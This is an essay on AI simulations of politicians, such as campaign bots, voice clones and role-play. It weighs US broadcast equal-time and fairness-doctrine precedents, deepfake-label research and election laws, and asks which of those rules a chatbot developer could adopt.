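*Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) describes two politicians who used AI simulations of themselves. Takahiro Anno, an independent candidate for governor of Tokyo, used an avatar that answered 8,600 questions from voters, and came fifth of 56 candidates. In Pakistan, the former prime minister Imran Khan used a clone of his voice to deliver speeches from prison. Nobody can tell how many votes the avatar won for Anno. Khan's case is clearer, because a ban on clones of politicians would have affected him far more than rivals who could speak in public.

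Campaigns in the United States use similar tools. *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (Javaid, 2026) describes bots that campaigns taught to sound like their candidates and exchange personalised texts with voters. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that campaigns use AI texting to hear from more voters than before, and sometimes to persuade them. A policy of refusing to simulate any politician would forbid bots that speak as a candidate even when the candidate has consented.

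If chatbots are allowed to simulate politicians, a rich campaign can pay for a better bot, but it also has an advantage if they refuse. It can hire engineers to adapt an open model, as Delphi was reported to have done for Dean.Bot, while a volunteer with an ordinary chatbot subscription is limited to what the chatbot will do. A model would probably also refuse less consistently for obscure politicians, because it first has to recognise the name, and this would leave a county commissioner less protected from fabricated quotations than a president.

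Limiting the refusal to the weeks before a vote would reduce these drawbacks. The best evidence for this limit is Hameleers and colleagues' finding that reputations mostly recovered within a week, which means politicians have time to recover from earlier fakes but not from one that appears on the eve of the vote. More than half of the 31 US states that had laws on political deepfakes by April 2026 limited them to a set period before an election, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026). But voters also have the most questions for someone like Anno in those weeks. The case for a time limit is therefore much stronger for clones, which can spread as if they were real evidence, than for a student's private role-play.

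### What disclosure has to achieve

Most of those state laws exempt material that carries a disclosure, and a rule against deception also depends on disclosure to keep people from being misled. But people can believe a label and still rely on what they saw.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed Americans a secretly filmed "confession" by a fictional local official who had taken a bribe. The video was either a deepfake or a real recording of an actor. Before watching, participants received no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a notice that this video was one. The table gives the share of each group who judged the official guilty and cited the video as a reason.

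| Warning | Deepfake | Real recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General reminder | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific notice | 47.1% | 65.8% |

Among people who saw a version with the incriminating words drowned out, the figure was 10.4%. The specific notice therefore removed much, but far from all, of the deepfake's influence. Of the 47 people who received either warning before the deepfake and accepted that it was fake, 21 still used it to conclude that the official was guilty. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each. The whole story was also invented, so some participants may have treated the clip as part of the plot. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found the same partial effect with 1,250 people in Britain. Its deepfake showed a witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run, rather than the politician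 speaking.

Labels on written arguments seem to do even less. For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as paying college athletes. The messages moved support by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. Among participants whose label named an AI or a human expert as the author, 92% believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

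The two results call for different responses. Readers who are persuaded by an argument they know a machine wrote have not been deceived, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors in those messages. But a viewer who still believes in the crime, despite knowing that the confession is fake, has a false belief about a person. A rule that only requires telling the audience it is watching AI would not prevent that. A developer therefore has good reason to refuse to make clones that show a politician admitting to a crime or withdrawing from a race, even if the user promises a label.

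More warnings may not always be better. A false notice made people less willing to believe a real recording, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Politicians can exploit such doubt, and researchers call the benefit the liar's dividend. In an experiment by Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), participants who saw footage of a scandal rated the politician's leadership more highly after the politician falsely called the footage a deepfake than after an apology. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings because they spread distrust without helping anyone identify a fake.

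Labels can be lost when content is copied. A screenshot of one answer from a persona bot doesn't include the notice shown at the start of the session, and a caption under a video disappears when someone downloads the file and uploads it elsewhere. A developer can at least require videos to carry a label inside the picture for their full length, so that removing it takes some effort. The label should name the maker as well as the technology. KSL describes an advertisement in which an AI-generated Talarico read old tweets aloud. If the tweets in such an advertisement are genuine, only the performance is false, and viewers need to know that the politician did not choose to give it.

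Plain text has no picture to carry a label, so anyone can copy a simulated senator's answer without the line above it that identifies it as a simulation. Herbold and colleagues report that a model could distinguish real *Question Time* answers from imitations with 89% accuracy, so it would still misclassify about one in nine. The duty to disclose therefore falls largely on the person who reposts the text, and a developer can enforce it only if that person is a customer it can identify.

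## Equal treatment of politicians, or balance in what is said

Audiences can learn from a label who made a simulation, but the label doesn't help the politicians whom nobody asked the model to play, or add the arguments that the simulated politician leaves out. A developer that permits simulations has to decide whether it owes the other side anything more, and the two broadcast rules suggest different answers.

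Under the equal-treatment view, which follows the equal-time rule, a model that will speak as one senator must do the same for comparable senators, and nobody judges what the simulated senators say. The balance view follows the fairness doctrine and holds that a simulation should come with contrasting views, or with corrections where the politician has the facts wrong, even if no user asks to hear from a rival.

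### The case for equal treatment

Equal-time rules suit people who do not trust anyone to judge political speech. Just before the 2024 election, Kamala Harris appeared in a short sketch on *Saturday Night Live*. The Trump campaign asked for equal time, and the next day NBC's stations ran two one-minute Trump commercials for free. Nobody had to decide whether the sketch flattered Harris or whether the commercials were accurate.

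Columbus (2026) tells that story in *Brendan Carr Has a Point About the Equal Time Rule*, an article on the legal website Lawfare that grudgingly defends the FCC's January 2026 notice on talk shows. Using online guest lists, he counted 30 appearances by current or former candidates on Stephen Colbert's late-night show in 2025 and early 2026. All but one of the guests were Democrats, and the exception was a former Republican congressman who had endorsed Harris. On the daytime show *The View*, the count was 31 to 4. Columbus finds these numbers hard to reconcile with the exemption for news interviews, which requires a programme to choose guests for their news value rather than to help a candidate.

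He calls Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, a partisan, and points out that the notice left out talk radio, where conservatives dominate. But he argues that repeal would shift power from officials like Carr to station owners, who could then favour whichever candidates they liked.

The guest counts are weaker evidence than they look, because they include former candidates, to whom the rule never applied, and do not show how many Republicans turned down an invitation. But anyone can repeat the count and get the same answer, which is not true of a ruling that a programme was "fair". A developer's critics could likewise list which politicians a model will and will not play.

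Janow (2008), in *Make Time for Equal Time*, went further than Columbus. Writing as a law student, he proposed that Congress repeal the news-interview exemption and extend the equal-time rule to cable networks, while keeping the exemptions for newscasts, documentaries and live news coverage. Interviews worried him most because they let candidates explain themselves in their own words. He argued that viewers can usually detect slanted reporting, but that inviting one candidate and not another gives the invited candidate a powerful advantage.

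Janow's main example was Arnold Schwarzenegger, who announced his run for governor of California on Jay Leno's *Tonight Show* in 2003. Leno later introduced him at his victory party. Janow thought it made little difference whether a host favoured a candidate out of conviction or for the ratings, since the other candidates were at a disadvantage either way. He answered the objection that cable had ended the shortage of channels by arguing that broadcast frequencies were still limited and that only a few companies could afford to run a network.

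That race had 135 candidates, more than any talk show could interview, which is a difficulty for Janow's proposal. Leno invited the others and offered them ten seconds each, but he played all their answers at the same time.

A chatbot could play all 135 without running out of airtime, but it could still repeat Leno's joke by giving one candidate a polished speech and the next a few weak sentences. Somebody therefore has to assess the quality of what it writes, so the promise that nobody rates the content holds only for its truth and fairness. Assessing quality is a smaller task than judging who is right about immigration, because a reader can see that one speech is fluent and another feeble without agreeing with either.

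### *Red Lion* and the case for balance

The fullest defence of a duty to the audience comes from *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC*, a 1969 U.S. Supreme Court decision. On 27 November 1964, a Pennsylvania radio station, WGCB, aired a 15-minute talk in which the Reverend Billy James Hargis discussed a book critical of Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate, and attacked its author, the journalist Fred Cook. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against city officials, and that Cook had worked for a Communist-affiliated publication and written the book to "smear and destroy" Goldwater.

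Cook demanded free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ruled that the broadcast was a personal attack, so WGCB had to send Cook a tape, transcript or summary and give him time to reply even if he would not pay for it. While the station fought this order, the FCC wrote its rules on personal attacks and political editorials. One appeals court upheld the order, another struck down the rules, and the Supreme Court heard the two cases together.

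The broadcasters argued that the First Amendment let them air whatever they chose on their frequencies and exclude whomever they chose. The Court answered that frequencies are scarce. If 100 people want licences and there are only 10 frequencies, the government has to turn 90 away, and the ten it licenses have no better constitutional claim to speak than the rest. The government may therefore require a licensee to act as a trustee for the community and share the frequency with people whose views would otherwise go unheard.

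The Court then held that "the right of the viewers and listeners, not the right of the broadcasters" came first. It reasoned that the First Amendment existed to give the public access to ideas, and that a private owner could frustrate that purpose just as a government could.

The broadcasters also warned that stations would avoid controversy if they had to give away airtime after every attack. The Court called this danger speculative, noted that the FCC could insist on coverage, and said it could reconsider if the broadcasters turned out to be right. It answered the argument that technology had ended the scarcity of frequencies by pointing out that demand had grown too, and that established stations owed much of their advantage to the government's original choice of licensees. The ruling was unanimous but depended on the medium, and five years later the Court struck down a similar right of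 reply for newspapers.

In *Red Lion*, the Court pointed out that a station could evade the equal-time rule by banning every candidate and giving its airtime to one side's supporters, because the rule covers only appearances by candidates. The fairness doctrine prevented this. A rule that required only equal treatment of politicians would similarly let an AI developer have its model refuse to play any politician while arguing one party's case in its own voice.

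The doctrine still has defenders. An essay on the progressive news site Common Dreams argues that rules promoting a diversity of views "aren't tantamount to censorship", and points to Britain, which has long had impartiality rules for broadcasters. Civil-rights activists used the doctrine against a segregationist television station in Jackson, Mississippi. Phyllis Schlafly used it to win coverage for her campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment, and the National Rifle Association supported it well into the 1980s. But the essay also acknowledges that the doctrine's effectiveness is debatable and that several presidents tried to use it against their opponents, and it calls applying the doctrine strictly to social media unfathomable.

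The argument about audiences may apply to AI better than the argument about frequencies. A person who asks a chatbot for a senator's case gets a fluent version of it and may see no other view in the conversation. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues suggests that a label is a poor substitute for a reply.

### A speech on immigration under both views

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write the speech a sitting senator would give on immigration. The senator wants to admit fewer people and often cites a crime figure that official statistics contradict.

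| | Equal treatment | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| What the model should write | The senator's case, as one-sided as the senator would make it | The same speech, accompanied by the main opposing arguments and a correction of the crime figure |
| Who must act | Users ask for any other senator they want; the developer makes sure that the model plays each one equally well | The developer, without waiting for a request |
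| What counts as a breach | The model refuses, waters down or caricatures a comparable senator | The user receives one side of a controversial issue and nothing to set against it |
| What a critic needs to prove it | At least two speeches | One conversation, and a judgement about what the issue is and which views on it count |

OpenAI's Model Spec makes an exception for role-play, which favors equal treatment over balance here. A practical reason for this is that the opposing arguments cannot go inside the speech, since the senator would never make them, and a student rehearsing for a debate may not want them below it every time.

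The fairness doctrine was more flexible than the table's version of the balance view, because the FCC judged a station's programming as a whole. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is probably the whole conversation. If so, the model could provide the speech and offer to write the other side's reply, and a user who declined would have had a fair opportunity to hear it. The correction is harder to leave optional, because a user who does not know that the crime figure is wrong has no reason to ask about it.

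The duty changes if the speech attacks a named rival, say by calling a challenger corrupt. Under the rules the Court upheld in *Red Lion*, a station could not answer on the target's behalf or choose someone else to do it. A model that adds "the challenger denies this" does what those rules forbade. Yet the developer could hardly send the challenger a transcript of a private conversation. In role-play, then, the audience still has a claim to hear another view, but the target mostly loses the right to give it in person.

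### From cigarettes to cars

The balance view depends on knowing when content takes a side on a controversial issue. An immigration speech plainly does, but the FCC had trouble applying the fairness doctrine to material that took sides only by implication.

In December 1966 John Banzhaf, a private citizen, asked the New York station WCBS-TV for free time to answer its cigarette commercials. He complained that they presented smoking as desirable and manly by showing youthful and sophisticated people enjoying cigarettes. None of the commercials argued that smoking was safe. The station replied that it had already covered the health question in its news programmes and had run free announcements from the American Cancer Society.

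The FCC sided with Banzhaf. It refused to order equal time, but it told stations that carried cigarette commercials to give "a significant amount of time" to the case against smoking. It also insisted that the ruling applied only to cigarettes.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order in *Banzhaf v. Federal Communications Commission* (1968). The judges reasoned that a debate does not test which side is right if only one side can afford constant access to the airwaves. They also said that someone who hears a hundred "yeses" for every "no", when the odds lie heavily the other way, is not well informed. But they called their approval cautious and tied it to an unusual set of facts: the danger was to life, it came from normal use of the product, and the Surgeon General's committee and Congress had already recognised it.

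The limit to cigarettes did not last. In February 1970 the environmental group Friends of the Earth complained to another New York station, WNBC-TV, about commercials for large-engined Fords and Chevrolets and for high-test leaded gasoline. The group said that these products worsened the city's air and that the commercials linked them with the good life, as cigarette commercials had done for smoking. The FCC rejected the complaint, warning that the same reasoning would also apply to commercials for detergents, electric power, aeroplanes and disposable containers.

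The D.C. Circuit overruled the Commission in *Friends of the Earth v. Federal Communications Commission* (1971). The judges saw no real distinction between the two hazards, and doubted that an asthmatic in New York would see one either. Cigarette commercials had already gone off the air on 2 January 1971, but the principle still applied. The Environmental Law Reporter (1971) already noted controversy over Americans' reliance on drugs and pills, which accounted for almost $298 million in advertising.

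The decisions that followed were hard to reconcile. Esso's commercials about Alaskan oil raised the issue of whether to build the Alaska pipeline, although they did not mention it. Military recruiting messages did not raise the issue of the draft or the Vietnam War. A car commercial that never mentioned pollution created a duty to present another view, but a commercial for a gasoline additive that promised to reduce car emissions did not.

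The FCC opened an inquiry in 1971 and abandoned this reasoning in its 1974 Fairness Report. Ordinary product commercials would no longer trigger the doctrine, however controversial the product. Advertisements would trigger it only if they took an obvious and meaningful part in a public debate. The FCC argued that ordinary commercials told the public nothing useful about either side of an issue, and that policing them distracted stations from programmes that informed the public.

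In *National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the D.C. Circuit left the new policy in place but doubted it would make the line much easier to draw. "The difference between obvious and unobvious advocacy is not obvious," the court wrote.

A developer that adopts the balance view would quickly meet the same difficulty. If a simulated senator reminisces about growing up on a cattle ranch, the cigarette ruling's logic suggests that the model might have taken a position on beef subsidies or methane. The 1974 policy would require contrasting views on the immigration speech but not on the ranch memories, which seems the only workable version for a model that answers questions on every subject. Someone would still have to decide how to treat the cases in between, such as a senator's fond account of a grandparent's arrival in America.

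Requiring balance also risks giving a false claim the same standing as a true one. Philip Napoli, a professor of public policy at Duke University, argues in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Lessons for social media from the Fairness Doctrine* (2020) that the doctrine let tobacco companies respond to reports that cigarettes cause cancer by falsely claiming there was no meaningful link. But the FCC did refuse to give the companies free time to rebut anti-smoking messages, and the D.C. Circuit agreed that concern for public health would hardly justify making stations tell people that smoking might be harmless.

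A duty of balance worked in the cigarette case because the authorities had stopped treating the main factual question as open. That supports correcting the senator's crime figure, since the model can cite official statistics. It helps less with the rest of the speech, because no official report can settle how many immigrants a country should admit. A model that adds "the other side" there has to decide how many sides there are and which version of each deserves space.

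### Rivals who never find out

Equal treatment avoids most of those judgements, but the broadcast version relied on rivals to enforce it. The Trump campaign could ask NBC for time because Harris had appeared on national television. If a chatbot writes a stirring speech for one senator and a dull one for her challenger, the two users who asked may be the only people who see them, and neither has a reason to compare them. The senator may not know that a model spoke as her.

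The fairness doctrine had a similar weakness. The D.C. Circuit observed that the FCC relied on complaints from people who watched a station regularly, knew that another view existed and cared enough to object. Many violations would therefore escape notice. Complaints may be even less likely when someone talks privately with a simulated politician, because the only listener is the person who chose that politician.

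Waiting for complaints would therefore leave equal treatment almost unenforced in role-play. Equal permission is easier to ensure than equal quality. A developer can make permission general from the start, so that any user who asks gets the challenger's speech and the challenger does not have to do anything. The developer must also look for differences in quality, for instance with paired-prompt tests, or let outsiders do so.

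Allowing users to simulate every politician on the same terms will not give those politicians equal exposure. Thousands of users may ask for a famous senator and only a dozen for her opponent. A broadcaster decides how much airtime each candidate gets, but here the users decide whom to simulate, so it is difficult to call the imbalance favouritism by the developer. That answer will not satisfy someone who cares mainly about what the public hears, and the balance view has the most to add on this point.

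The senator may have a different complaint, that the simulated speech misrepresents her. Equal treatment does not help her, since a model that misstates every senator's position equally often treats them all alike. The duty to notify in the *Red Lion* rules comes closer to what she needs, at least for persona bots. A developer could require anyone who puts a simulated senator on a public website to inform her office and provide a way to report errors. Notifying her would take the builder one email and would not give her a veto. In private role-play, any equivalent would expose the user's conversation, so the senator has to depend on how carefully the developer checked the model before anyone used it.

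## Whether a simulated politician is like a candidate on the air

The equal-time rule assumes that a real candidate is speaking. When Kamala Harris went on *Saturday Night Live*, she decided to appear, and voters could hold her to what she said. A simulated senator's words come from a model, usually without the senator's knowledge. This difference affects broadcast law's ban on censorship most.

### Whose words they are

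The National Association of Broadcasters' *Political Broadcast Catechism* (2000), a handbook for stations, shows how strictly Section 315 bans stations from censoring candidates. A station may not cut a song from a candidate's advertisement even if the candidate has no right to use it. It may not move an advertisement with graphic pictures of abortions to an hour when few children are watching. It may warn a candidate that a passage could lead to a lawsuit, but it must air the passage if the candidate insists.

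In *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court inferred stations' immunity from defamation claims from this ban. A. C. Townley, a candidate for the U.S. Senate in 1956, used airtime on WDAY to accuse his opponents of conspiring with the Farmers Union to establish a "Communist Farmers Union Soviet right here in North Dakota". The organisation sued both Townley and the station for libel. The North Dakota courts dismissed the claim against the station because the law had barred it from removing the accusation.

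The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in *Farmers Educational & Cooperative Union v. WDAY, Inc.* Justice Frankfurter, writing for the dissenters, accepted that the station could not have cut the speech, but he thought the Court was taking a decision about liability away from the states.

The immunity applies only when the station has no control over the speech. If a party chairman speaks instead of the candidate, the station may edit the speech, and the National Association of Broadcasters warns that the station is then liable for any slander it leaves in.

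An AI developer is in the second position. It trains the model and can filter its output, and no statute obliges it to carry a simulated senator's remarks. The reasoning in *WDAY* therefore gives it no immunity. In that case, the Farmers Union could still sue Townley, who had made the accusation. But if a simulated senator libels someone, the real senator has said nothing, and the courts would have to divide responsibility among the user, the firm that built the bot and the developer.

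A ban on censorship would also fit chatbots poorly. Congress wanted to keep station owners from tampering with candidates' words, but the same ban applied to a chatbot would stop the developer from correcting words the model made up. The senator being simulated has more reason than anyone to want those corrected.

A campaign's own bot is more like a candidate on the air if it only retrieves answers the campaign wrote, because the words are then the candidate's. A developer that softened one campaign's answers but not its rival's would be doing what Congress feared stations would do. But most persona bots compose new sentences, so a candidate who approves the bot has not approved everything it says.

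### Whether an impression counts as a use

The FCC's *The Law of Political Broadcasting & Cablecasting* (1984), a guide to its rulings, counts only a candidate's personal appearance, by voice or picture, as a "use" that entitles rivals to airtime. Its eleven examples of uses do not include an actor's impression, so whether an impression counts has to be inferred. It probably doesn't, because an impressionist appears with her own voice and face. Maya Rudolph had played Harris on *Saturday Night Live* for weeks before Harris herself appeared on the show and NBC gave Trump airtime.

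Drawings make the inference less secure. In 1980, the FCC ruled that a drawing of a candidate's face could make a whole advertisement a use if viewers could recognise the candidate. A candidate doesn't have to take part in a drawing, and a video clone is arguably a very good drawing. When an off-camera announcer runs for office, the FCC's test is whether listeners can recognise the voice. Voices are a harder case because a good impressionist would pass that test as well as a good clone.

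The FCC has also changed its mind about appearances that the candidate did not approve. Until 1991, any "positive" appearance counted as a use. If a group put a candidate's picture in an advertisement endorsing her, her rivals could claim time, even if she thought the group's support would hurt her. The *Codification of the Commission's Political Programming Policies* (1991) limited uses to appearances that the candidate controlled, approved or sponsored after qualifying as a candidate. The FCC argued that the word "use" implied at least tacit participation. Stations could also check for approval without assessing the content, and candidates would answer only for messages they had authorised.

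A commenter representing independent television stations objected that candidates could channel money to friendly groups whose advertisements would no longer count as uses. The FCC called this danger "purely speculative". The narrower definition took effect on 3 January 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC Revises 'Political Programming Policy'* (1992). The FCC dropped it in 1994, and since then a use has again been any positive appearance in which the audience can identify the candidate. The National Association of Broadcasters tells stations that the candidate need not control the appearance.

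The table applies both definitions to a woman running for governor. The entries marked "probably" are inferences from the rulings on photographs and drawings.

| What the station airs | Before 1992 and since 1994 | 1992 to 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Her own advertisement | Use | Use |
| A supporter's advertisement with her photograph, without her approval | Use | Not a use |
| A rival's attack advertisement with her photograph | Not a use | Not a use |
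| An actor's flattering impression | Probably not a use | Probably not a use |
| A flattering video clone that she approved | Probably a use | Probably a use |
| A flattering video clone that she did not approve | Probably a use | Not a use |
| A clone that shows her taking a bribe | Not a use | Not a use |

Neither definition covers the bribery clone, which would do her the most harm, so a developer needs a separate rule against deception.

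The closest precedent for a text bot is teletext, which sent pages of text and simple graphics to home televisions over a spare part of the broadcast signal. The FCC argued that a candidate could not "use" teletext, because text has no voice or picture. Bork (1986) disagreed in *Telecommunications v. Federal Communications*, which also held that the fairness doctrine was not a statutory duty. He thought the definition of "use" should suit the medium, so that a candidate's personal statements, reprinted speeches and policy papers could all count.

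Everything on Bork's list comes from the candidate, so a persona bot that quotes a senator's speeches would fit the list, but one that invents her view of a bill she has never discussed would not.

A developer can borrow from both of the FCC's definitions. Approval better shows whose bot it is, and a campaign should be responsible for a bot it has approved. But a flattering bot helps a candidate whether or not she approved it. Dean.Bot came from a super PAC that was not allowed to coordinate with Dean Phillips, a situation close to the one the independent stations had worried about. A developer that lets one candidate's admirers build a bot should therefore offer the same terms to every other candidate's admirers.

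### One programme and many conversations

A broadcast reaches everyone who tunes in, whether or not they wanted to hear the candidate, and all of them hear the same thing. A person who talks to a simulated senator has usually asked for the simulation, and steers what it says. If one user asks about the senator's best vote and another asks about the worst, they will come away with different impressions of the senator.

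The FCC made a similar argument about teletext. It said readers could "skip, scan and select" what they wanted, so rules written for viewers were unsuitable. The court rejected this argument because the law defines broadcasting as radio communication intended for the public, and under the FCC's own precedents the size of the audience did not matter.

A private role-play is least like a broadcast because it isn't intended for the public. A persona bot is open to everyone, but each visitor has a different conversation with it, so a rival has no fixed statement to answer. A clone is most like a broadcast because one file can reach a whole electorate that didn't ask for it.

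In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's primary, voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two FCC Actions on AI* (2024) describes the $6 million fine the FCC proposed for the political consultant allegedly responsible. The FCC's case concerned a robocall campaign with a faked caller ID. The calls went to individual telephones but, like a broadcast, carried one message to many people. Giving Biden's rivals equal time would not have helped, because the calls wronged Biden and the voters.

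Developers can therefore apply stricter rules as the audience grows. A simulation that a student uses to rehearse should be done competently but needs few other rules. A video made to be shared needs a label, and it also needs the politician's consent if viewers could mistake it for real.

### Licensed frequencies and private models

*Red Lion* rested on the scarcity of frequencies, and the Supreme Court reached the opposite result for newspapers in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). A Florida law gave candidates a right to free space if a newspaper attacked them. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, claimed that right after the *Miami Herald* published editorials against him. His side argued that many cities now had only one newspaper and that hardly anyone could afford to start another. The justices took this argument seriously but struck the law down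 as an intrusion on editors' judgement.

Bork thought the contrast between the two cases made little sense. He pointed out that newsprint, ink and delivery trucks are scarce too, and nobody thinks this entitles the government to supervise newspapers. He still applied *Red Lion* to teletext, because it travelled over broadcast frequencies and only the Supreme Court could change its own rule.

Chatbots need no licence and use no broadcast frequency, so *Red Lion* does not cover them, even on Bork's reluctant reading. Only a few companies can afford the chips to train a leading model, but Tornillo's argument from that kind of economic scarcity failed.

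*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is closer to AI. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social networks remove and rank posts, partly because legislators believed the networks silenced conservatives. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority also said that a company makes expressive choices when it selects and orders posts for a feed, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of opinion. Jayne's *Fairness Doctrine 2.0* had predicted in 2018 that courts would strike down any attempt by the FCC to regulate political speech online.

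A law that required chatbots to answer every simulated speech with contrasting views would face the same objection, though the outcome isn't certain. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company is still expressing anything when it leaves the decisions to an AI tool. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit against the companion-chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. If other courts do the same, legislatures will have more room to pass such a law.

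The First Amendment restricts governments, and OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies. A developer may adopt its own rule, such as equal treatment, balance, or a refusal to play any politician, and *Moody* probably protects that choice. It would probably also protect a developer that openly favoured one party. The court cases therefore settle who may impose a rule on AI companies, but not which rule a conscientious company should choose.

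### Laws on deepfakes and AI labels

Governments have had only slightly more success with laws against deception than they would have with a duty of balance. Burniston (2025) counts 21 US states that passed laws on AI in political advertising before the 2024 election, and more have followed.

California's laws went furthest and met the most resistance. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody of a Harris campaign advertisement that used a clone of her voice to mock her qualifications. Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed two bills. One banned materially deceptive election content around the time of a vote. It allowed labelled parody, but the label had to be as large as the largest other text on the screen. On Kohls's video, a label that size would have filled the frame. The other bill required large platforms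 to remove or label such content.

Kohls sued, and in *Kohls v. Bonta* federal judge John Mendez suspended most of the first law within weeks. In August 2025 he ruled against both laws. He held that the ban on deceptive content violated the First Amendment because it reached far beyond the harm it was meant to prevent and the state could have relied on counter-speech. He also held that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from liability for what users post. In Minnesota, courts declined on procedural grounds to suspend a deepfake law, and the social network X brought its own challenge in 2025.

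Federal officials could not agree on whether existing law was enough. The Federal Election Campaign Act forbids campaigns from fraudulently claiming to speak for an opponent. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) describes a dispute over fake pictures of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, which Ron DeSantis's campaign circulated. The Republican National Committee argued that the law covers only impersonation, so the pictures were lawful as long as DeSantis's campaign did not pose as Trump's. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write a new rule and said the existing ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

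A developer should also distinguish between a false picture of a politician and a false statement in her voice. Both can deceive, but only the statement is a simulation, so a policy that covers only impersonation would miss the picture.

In July 2024 the FCC proposed that stations ask political advertisers whether their ads contained AI-generated content and, if so, announce it on air. In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, Carr (2024) called this an eleventh-hour rule change that echoed a Democratic National Committee initiative. Americans for Prosperity (2024), a conservative advocacy group, objected that the proposal defined AI-generated content so broadly that it would suppress protected speech. EPIC, a privacy group that wanted the rule, complained that viewers would learn too little from the label and asked that stations also find out how the advertiser had used AI.

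Both groups had noticed that a disclosure saying only that an advertisement contains AI does not distinguish a computer-generated sunset from an AI clone of a rival candidate. The FCC had not adopted the proposal when Carr became its chairman in January 2025.

The ban on censorship makes the broadcast problem worse. Suppose a Senate candidate buys an advertisement in which a clone of her opponent confesses to taking bribes, and she appears at the end to say she paid for it. Under the rulings in the FCC's 1984 guide, her brief appearance makes the whole advertisement a use, so the station may not cut the confession. For this reason, Dickinson Wright expects in *AI in Political Advertising* that challenges based on Section 315 will weaken the state deepfake laws. Public Citizen, a consumer group, told the FCC that the ban was already blocking state rules for broadcasters and discouraging stations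 from requiring labels even on advertisements they knew to be deceptive.

Stations do have one power that resembles labelling. If a candidate's advertisement does not identify who paid for it, the station must add the identification, even if this covers part of the picture. The FCC treats this as an exception to the ban on censorship, which suggests that an AI label need not count as censorship either. But Congress required advertisers to name their sponsors, and the Institute for Free Speech's *Comments to the FCC on Proposed A.I. Rulemaking* points out that Congress has passed nothing comparable for AI. An AI developer does not face this problem, since it can refuse to make the fake confession.

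The European Union has chosen to require labels rather than impose bans. Article 50 of its AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines, unless this is obvious, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The disclosure for evident satire can be discreet enough not to spoil the work. AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Companies that generate synthetic content must also mark it in a form that software can detect. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, though the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to give systems already on the market longer to add the marks.

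The Act would require a simulated senator on a civics website to disclose that it is a machine, but it would not require the site to offer a simulation of the senator's opponent or present the other side of an argument.

### Which broadcast lessons carry over

| Broadcast practice | Fate | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals get the same terms | Transfers | Let users and campaigns simulate any comparable politician |
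| An advertisement names its sponsor | Transfers | Have public bots and clones name their maker as well as the technology |
| A use requires a voice or picture | Needs changing | Include text, and ask whether people would take the words for the politician's own |
| The candidate's approval decides whether an appearance counts (1992 to 1994) | Needs changing | Use approval to decide who answers for a bot, but not whether rivals deserve the same terms |
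| The station keeps a public file of appearances | Needs changing | List public persona bots, and leave private conversations out |
| The station may not censor | Fails | Correct the model's errors, except in words that a candidate wrote |
| The station is immune from defamation claims | Fails | Expect some responsibility for what the model writes |
| Scarce frequencies justify a legal duty | Fails | Adopt fairness rules voluntarily, and defend them on their merits |

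## Which politicians and programmes count as comparable

A developer that promises comparable politicians the same terms still has to decide which politicians are comparable. Most of the hard disputes over the equal-time rule were about that question or about which programmes the rule covered.

### Lar Daly and the minor candidates

Lar Daly sold stools in Chicago and ran repeatedly for mayor and president. In 1959 he entered both parties' mayoral primaries, campaigning for legalised gambling and against public schools, and complained that television news had shown his opponents but not him. According to Time's *The Press Free Equal Ridiculous*, the CBS station WBBM-TV had shown film of the Republican, Timothy Sheehan, filing his nomination petition, and of the Democratic mayor, Richard J. Daley, greeting the president of Argentina.

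Until then the FCC had excused routine news coverage. This time it ruled that the statute had no exception for news, so Daly could claim time for both clips. Most stations gave it to him. CBS's president, Frank Stanton, accused the FCC of substituting "a ridiculous mathematical formula" for editors' judgement, and President Eisenhower also called the ruling ridiculous. On rehearing, the FCC admitted that its reading might seem "harsh or unduly rigid" (quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Branch v. Federal Communications Commission*, 1987), but said it could not ignore the law's unconditional language. Congress added the four news exemptions within three months.

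The exemptions protected news coverage, but not free time that a network gave directly to candidates. The FCC's *The Handling of Public Issues Under the Fairness Doctrine* (1972) counts 14 presidential candidates on state ballots in 1960. They included a Vegetarian, the nominee of the American Beat Consensus, and Daly for the Tax Cut Party. A network that gave John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon an hour each might have owed an hour to each of the others. Congress suspended the rule for that year's presidential and vice-presidential races, and the television networks gave away more than 39 hours. Four of those hours were the Kennedy-Nixon debates, which drew an average of 70 million viewers.

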